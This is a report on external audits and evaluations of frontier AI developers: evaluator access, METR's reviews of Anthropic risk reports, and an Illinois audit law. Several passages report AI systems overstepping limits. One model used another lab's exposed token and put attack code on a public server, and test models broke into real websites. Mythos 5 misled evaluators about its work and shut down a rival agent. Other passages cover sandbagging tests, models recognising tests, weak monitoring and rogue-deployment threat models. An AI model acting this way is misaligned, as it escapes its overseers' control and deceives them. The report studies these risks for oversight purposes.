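More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. For example, access to next-word probabilities lets an evaluator get a precise estimate from fewer runs, which saves time. But a complete description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) as reliably as examining the model's internals might.

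### How shallow access hides a capability

Suppose a biology test has 100 questions, and the developer treats a score above 50 as dangerous. A version of the model without refusals would score 80. The public version's safety training makes it refuse 90 of the questions, regardless of whether it could answer them correctly, so it answers ten and gets about eight right. An evaluator who has only the public version and counts refusals as wrong answers would record a score of about 8 and report that the model is far below the threshold.

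The score of 8 fairly measures what an ordinary user would get, but it understates the model's ability. A user who gets around the refusals, or someone who steals the weights and trains the refusals away, also gets the other 72 answers.

AL1 access would prevent this mistake because it includes a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It is less certain to help if a model underperforms on purpose. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting to it that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo could also read its reasoning, and found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the comparison samples. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the good result harder to interpret. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported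 the result with too much confidence.

A small computing budget can also cause tests to understate a model's abilities. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of hacking skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

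### The developers' case for limits

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a developer could lose, and a leak cannot be undone. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of accidental exposure. The other risks they list include copying a model by querying it at scale, stealing an evaluator's password, and using an account that should have expired.

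Trade secrets can leak even if the model's weights stay secure. Researchers have shown that next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A test report may itself be dangerous, for example if it explains how to defeat a filter or names the laboratory step where a model helps most.

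These concerns are reasonable, but the evidence that evaluators cause such losses is thin. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations. Of those examples, only LLaMA involves a model that leaked after its developer had approved outsiders to study it. Meta had given out copies of the weights, so the case is a good argument against doing the same with evaluators, but a much weaker one against letting them study a model on the developer's own computers.

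In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests by outside evaluators had affected real systems. The AI Security Institute had turned off the filters against cyberattacks and given models internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside services, used an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed, and put attack code on a server that the public could reach. The Institute found 19 such events, 17 of them involving another company's models.

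At Irregular, a configuration error connected a test to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain, and the model broke into the real site.

OpenAI did not report losing weights or trade secrets in either incident. The incidents are a reason for stricter containment when evaluators remove a model's safeguards, but not for giving evaluators less information. OpenAI said it would review its terms for outside testing, including when to allow internet access, how to monitor a test and when to stop it.

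### Ways to share secrets

Developers can reduce most of these risks without denying evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues collect methods from other industries. Evaluators can work on the company's premises and read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Their accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record every file they open. A controlled interface can keep the weights on the developer's servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends combining several such measures to guard against both hackers and dishonest insiders.

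Another method is a clean team, a small group with sole access to the sensitive material that passes on only its conclusions. Companies use clean teams in mergers, when rivals must compare confidential figures before the deal closes. In an AI audit, specialists who had agreed not to work for a competitor could examine the training methods and tell the lead auditor only whether the company's claims were true. The lead auditor would have to rely on work it could not fully check.

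Non-disclosure agreements are the cheapest way to protect a developer's confidential material, and OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign them. They give the company a legal remedy after a leak but cannot recover stolen model weights. Unlike supervising evaluators in a room or giving them accounts that expire, these agreements can also stop an evaluator from publishing a finding.

Evaluators also have to protect their test questions from the developer. OpenAI has agreed in some cases not to keep the data from a test. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores and keeps a separate set of questions that it never shares. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, SecureBio has reason to suspect that the shared ones have leaked.

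Some of these methods are used much more than others. Testing through an interface is routine, and the AI Security Institute assessed 30 models this way or by other means between 2023 and 2025. METR and Apollo have been able to read the reasoning of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the Institute and CAISI details of their safety filters, including known weaknesses. Secure enclaves are much less developed, and Google's August 2026 test was only a small pilot. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a model whose weights were not public.

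### When a developer refuses access

An auditor who is refused access should not treat the missing evidence as a pass or the refusal as proof of wrongdoing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a refusal is unjustified. That inference should be weaker the more often companies with nothing to hide also refuse.

Suppose one developer in five has a serious problem in the area that the auditor wants to examine. Developers with a problem refuse access 60% of the time, and those without one refuse 30% of the time. The chance that a developer who refuses has a problem is

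0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3

The refusal raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 33%, so the developer is still more likely not to have one. If access became so routine that only 5% of developers without a problem refused it, the same calculation would give 75%. Agreed standards such as AEF-1 would therefore make a refusal more informative, even if they could not force any company to open its records. Because practice varies so much today, a refusal alone justifies only modest suspicion.

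An auditor who is refused access can learn more by asking why and proposing a safer alternative. A developer that won't send its weights to an outsider but will allow a supervised session on its own computers is probably worried about theft. Security is a less convincing explanation if the developer refuses both and offers no other way to check the claim being audited.

Either way, the auditor should conclude only what its evidence supports. In the biology example, an evaluator without the unrestricted version could report that the public product gave few useful answers with its safeguards on, but not that the model lacked the knowledge. Depending on how much of the audit the refusal of access affects, an auditor would qualify its opinion, disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

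An evaluator that turns down a contract because the access is too shallow protects its reputation, but the public may learn nothing. No report appears, and the developer can look for a less demanding evaluator. An evaluator that accepts the contract may still need the developer's approval to disclose that it was refused access. The contract could solve this by letting the evaluator state, without anyone's approval, what access it requested, what it received and which conclusions it could not reach as a result.

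## METR's reviews of risk at Anthropic and other developers

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the nonprofit METR reviewed five of Anthropic's written arguments about the risks of its models. Each time, Anthropic made the case and METR judged it after reading nonpublic material, much as in an attestation engagement. METR calls the results reviews. They would probably rank in the lower half of AVERI's scale because METR relied heavily on what Anthropic chose to share.

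METR agreed all five times that the risk was low. It was often unpersuaded by Anthropic's reasons for thinking so.

### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for duties the company might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

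The report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It examined nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or distorting decisions inside a major government. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

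METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the unpublished material behind its verdict. METR read the full report, a draft of the internal review, samples from Anthropic's earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that the model fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. It also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions behind METR's judgement in an "assurance checklist", similar to the letter a company signs for its financial auditor. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

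Some answers led METR to ask how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a deceptive persona in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion and its reasoning on all nine routes, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do simple misaligned reasoning, pursuing aims its developers did not intend, without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. METR thought this unlikely, and the objection lowered its confidence only slightly.

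Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several drafts, and the report improved. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers what kind of withheld evidence showed that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

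### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, again concluding that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed both the version it received on 11 February and a revised one it received 20 days later. It read a draft internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also drew on its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

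METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees with the overall conclusion but has two main objections to the evidence. The first is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios, including traps designed to tempt a misaligned model, without studying in depth whether Opus 4.6 recognised them and behaved better as a result. The second is that Anthropic's assessment missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspects that there was more.

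METR's other objection was to Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do long autonomous work. This was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It could still accept the conclusion because it agreed with a separate claim, that even if the model had bad goals, limits on its planning, together with Anthropic's security and monitoring, would make ambitious harm very difficult. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

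Private answers from Anthropic changed several of METR's judgements. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but people had checked those environments and found nothing more worrying there. METR downgraded that issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted that one test of covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

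Months later, Anthropic learned of an incident that had occurred before the review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic had found three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained the fourth case, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

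The incident happened in testing, so METR's remark about public use still holds. But Anthropic took about seven months to find it. If serious incidents can go unnoticed that long, a few weeks without a known one after a release are weak evidence. The discovery also suggests that outside review has a benefit not reflected in the verdict, since a company may find its own mistakes while gathering the files.

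### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the argument

On 8 May 2026 METR published a review of a different kind of claim. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from "automated R&D". This means a model taking over the work of researchers in some field. For this review, METR had some additional unpublished material and reused some from its earlier review.

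METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the research alone.

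METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

A made-up example shows how both judgements can be right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can automate research in some field. A weak survey gives a "no" 90% of the time when the model can't do this and 60% of the time when it can. A "no" from the survey lowers the reader's estimate only to about 7%, which is too high to call "very low". An independent test gives a "no" 95% of the time when the model can't automate the research and 5% of the time when it can. A "no" from the test as well lowers the estimate to about 0.4%, so the conclusion is well supported, but almost all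 the support comes from the test.

An auditor reviewing a risk report can judge both whether the risk is low and whether the company has shown that it is low. METR concluded that the risk was low but that Anthropic had not shown it. Reporting only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would leave out the second finding, which is the more useful one. Some of METR's extra evidence did not exist until the model was in use, so it could not have supported the release decision. The company's next model may be much more capable, and at its release nobody will have months of public experience with it to make up for a weak argument.

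### How METR reports its findings

For both Opus 4.6 and the automated R&D section, METR published two reviews together, one of the report as Anthropic first submitted it and one of the revised version. METR tells readers to rely on the first. Each review has an appendix that describes the review process and explains how the two versions differ.

Readers who see only a final report can't tell how many errors an outsider found before the company fixed them. Fixing the errors is good for safety, but the original submission is better evidence of how carefully the company works before anyone has checked its work. In the pilot, METR reduced this information to a footnote about the number of issues. The later method lets readers see which arguments Anthropic was willing to submit.

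METR also comments on what Anthropic removes from its public reports. It considers the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons are sound, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in knowing, and whether the redacted text affects any of METR's substantive disagreements. In the pilot, the redactions covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and METR found them reasonable. For Opus 4.6, METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, and that a redaction labelled as protecting public safety also protected the company's own security.

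METR checked the five redacted passages of the Opus 4.6 report, but did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private correspondence. This is a large gap in the method, because some of those answers led METR to drop or downgrade an issue, and readers can see the label "resolved by private correspondence" but not the facts that resolved the issue.

### October 2026: the withheld examples

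On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a longer risk report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, used inside the company, that it called Model 2. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", the Japanese technology site ITmedia reported. In controlled tests under extreme conditions, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival AI agent.

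Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk is "low". It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent narrower kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

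METR published its assessment of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October, almost ten weeks after the report came out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the assessment "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. They did not have the fuller access that Anthropic announced in October.

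METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The argument from limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model, so their agreement with Anthropic will not last long.

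The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, METR had found that the redacted text made little difference to its conclusions.

Leaving out examples can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a public report describes ten incidents, nine of which the company's monitors caught. The internal version describes ten more, of which the monitors caught four. Readers of the public version would put the success rate at 90%, while the full record gives 65%. The company may have had a good reason to withhold each of the ten, such as protecting a security measure. Failures can still make up a larger share of the withheld cases than of the published ones, because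 describing a failure is more likely to help an attacker than describing a success.

METR could warn that the public picture of Anthropic's monitoring was too favourable, but readers could not see the examples and so could not judge how much worse the monitoring looked. They have to trust METR's finding, though a regulator with the internal report could check it.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to its wording and method after hearing from the company, but didn't change its conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favour. But, as with OpenAI's right to approve publications, the public would probably never have known if the company had blocked the review.

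### The November review

Anthropic's August report also contained a new section on automated R&D, for which METR had far more information. From mid-August to late October it analysed internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews, according to extracts quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic withheld some relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

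In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate report, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

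As METR received more detailed information, it changed its opinion several times about what might slow this progress, and it said it was not confident in its latest opinion. A reviewer who stopped after the first batch of files would have published a different assessment.

METR had deeper access, but the redactions were also heavier. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could tell readers about the removals and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would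 increase the risk METR was worried about.

His second reason is serious, since an audit that reveals how to speed up AI development could do harm. But it does not justify keeping the full version from a government body that can protect secrets. Readers of the public version know roughly how worried METR was, but they have only the weaker part of its evidence.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR set the question itself instead of reviewing an argument written by a company, and it examined all four companies over the same month, from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were releasing anything.

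METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR considered whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

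METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the text of the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

METR acknowledges limits to this independence. Any company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the disclosure of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some interesting supporting detail without telling readers.

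METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected what it wrote, though it stands by its conclusions. It challenged relatively few redactions and avoided obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR lists these omissions as effects of the relationship, but a careful auditor might have left out such claims anyway, so readers cannot tell how much the relationship changed the report.

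The lack of comparisons makes the report less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know which company is safest. It may also be why four competitors agreed to take part.

### Changing terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

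| Work | What the company controlled | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Disclosure of its own non-public information, and whether to stay in the project | Only those it judged highly relevant, by its own choice |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Publication of the review and everything in it | That Anthropic had made none |
| Automated R&D review, November 2026 | Disclosure of any non-public information | That Anthropic had made some, and whether findings depended on them |
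| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Narrowly defined redactions, but no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Its objections to particular redactions, without revealing their content |

The November review was published after the new arrangement began but was not part of it. The terms in the last row had therefore not yet faced their real test, a public dispute over a redaction that Anthropic insists on and METR thinks unjustified. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in a separate pilot, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring, published only a broad summary, and had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions.

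Anthropic reserves its best terms for METR. It is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

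### METR's own independence

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, which removes the most obvious reason to please a client. It does accept free use of the companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that free use of models is worth a great deal of money, since it is what the companies sell. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

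The funding links are less direct. The charity Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, once funded the organisation METR split from. Gyges reports that METR has largely ended this link, but that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes there is no proof. Holden Karnofsky, the charity's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and was one of the four people who wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

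None of this shows that METR softened a verdict. It has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic, including the miscounted survey answer, the weaker monitoring and the understated acceleration, which a reviewer that only wanted to please would have left out. Still, METR has accepted the overall conclusion every time. That may be because the risk really was low, or because METR feels free to criticise the argument but is reluctant to reject the conclusion. In Gujarat, researchers could tell honest auditors from lenient ones by measuring emissions again, but nobody has a second measurement of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

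Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "auditing". Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. On this view, even a reviewer with no ties to the industry would have to rely on judgement, so the public needs to see as much of the evidence as possible. Heavy redaction is therefore a bigger problem than in a financial audit, where readers can at least assume that the auditor followed a known procedure.

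METR's small size also limits its reviews. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom work on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands of employees. Six embedded people can follow a few important questions closely but cannot watch the whole company.

The company also decides whether a review happens. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review of its risk reports, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. McCandlish says that Anthropic began the process that led to the November findings. The company chose METR, set the limits of its access and, as Gyges stresses, can end the embedded arrangement. A bank, by contrast, cannot choose or dismiss the supervisor that a regulator places inside it. The day before Anthropic announced the new access, METR published the conditions it wants from developers,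 including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions, but it has no power to impose them.

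## Illinois: the first law to require audits of frontier developers

From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, whereas Anthropic could choose whether to let METR review its risk reports. No other American state had such a requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. The Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

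### Which developers need an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to every "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, use the same two thresholds.

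Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the first threshold. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's original training and 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in mid-2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also interprets each of the three state laws as applying to developers based elsewhere if people in that state can use their models.

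The revenue threshold keeps small companies out. It also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell yet, however powerful its model.

The law covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The law does not cover emotional dependence or discrimination.

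### Earlier attempts in California and New York

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have had to assess each model's risks, subject to third-party auditing, before using or releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

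The bill's successor, SB 53, originally required audits from 2030, but the Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed the requirement in 2025, nomadsvagabonds reported at the time in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement, after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

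Both states ended up relying mostly on what developers publish about themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that, without outside verification, California could enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases.

### What the auditor checks

The Illinois audit covers only Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check them.

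The framework must apply to all the developer's frontier models and address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. An auditor who looked only at the public chatbot would miss much of what the law covers.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people with enough authority in charge of them. This lets the auditor criticise a weak process even if the company followed it.

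The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. The audit clause doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, and it provides no way to settle disputes over what is necessary. To protect secrets, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but limits on copying and note-taking leave less evidence in the file that auditors normally keep so that someone else can check their work.

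### What the public and the state receive

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first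 reports could appear as late as 2029.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General may ask for access to the report, but the developer can make the same kinds of redactions for them as for the public. *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a client alert in the National Law Review, says that developers will share full reports with the state, but the text of the Act contradicts this.

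Another provision exempts any unredacted audit report held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit or from a company that volunteered it, but the Act does not require developers to provide one. Officials could still argue for fewer redactions than in the public version. The Act allows only "necessary" redactions, and showing a trade secret to an official who can keep it confidential is less harmful than publishing it.

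An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, would have given the state better access. A second amendment, filed eight days later, rewrote the audit clause.

| | Draft of 11 May 2026 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Auditing standard | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
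| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
| Financial ties | No rule | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Failures the report must describe | Any the auditor identified | Material deviations |
| Redactions when the state asks for the report | Only those federal law requires | Those that protect trade secrets, security or public safety |

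The rewrite made the auditor more independent and better qualified, but the state and the public will learn less from the report. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the state agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI had all requested or recommended amendments, but it does not specify who asked for which change.

A developer that skips the audit, publishes a defective document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more, so the penalty for skipping a first audit might be no higher than the price of an audit at that level. The audit clause includes no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

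### What "substantially complied" would tell a reader

The Act does not define "substantially complied". Suppose two developers each make 100 commitments in their frameworks and keep 97. The first files three documents late, while the second skips three safety tests before releasing its most capable model. A sensible auditor would give only the first a favourable report, but the Act does not require auditors to weigh failures by their seriousness.

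The Act also does not specify whether an audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so a brief review and a thorough one could both conclude that the developer "substantially complied". A careful reader could tell them apart by the description of methods, unless the developer had redacted it.

Still, some allowance for small failures is useful, because it lets an Illinois auditor reserve an unfavourable conclusion for failures that matter, which auditors of online platforms in the EU cannot do.

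### A clean audit of a weak framework

A developer can comply fully with Section 10 and still be unsafe, because it writes its own framework. The Act lists the subjects the framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Under the Act, the auditor assesses compliance and internal controls, not whether the risks are acceptable, although Crowell & Moring describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations".

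The audit gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. If a developer promises never to release a model until outside biologists have tested it, then releases one without consulting anyone, it has broken its framework and could face a penalty. A developer that promised only that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate" could do the same and still comply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that several developers' frameworks already contain commitments too vague to audit.

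A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore relax a rule shortly before a release that would have broken it, though the public would see the change and the company's reason for it.

The ban on false statements partly makes up for this. If a developer publicly states that its model gives no useful help with nerve agents, an auditor checking compliance with all of Section 10 has to look at the test results to consider whether that is true. However, the ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith. Most commentators also describe the audit's scope more narrowly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini treats it as a check on the Act's framework requirements. If auditors do the same, they may never check what a developer tells the public about risk.

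### Standards, accreditation and payment

In American accountancy, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They cover matters such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence, but not how to judge whether a model's safeguards would stop a terrorist. The Act does not identify any other standards.

In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected mainly that developers could not comply because frontier safety had no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. It asked legislators to remove the audit clause or first study whether such audits were feasible.

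NetChoice is right that there is no agreed standard for auditing frontier safety, but "impossible" is too strong. An auditor could use ISAE 3000 to check whether a company had kept specific promises, and AEF-1 for the technical evaluations. Neither would help an auditor decide whether the promises were good enough, but the Act doesn't require that. NetChoice also objected to a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the bill that passed does not contain this ban.

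Illinois does not accredit auditors. At a committee hearing on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being one. The final wording probably would prevent that, but the developer initially decides whether an auditor is competent, and the Act creates no body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work. California has since created a voluntary credential for AI auditors under SB 813.

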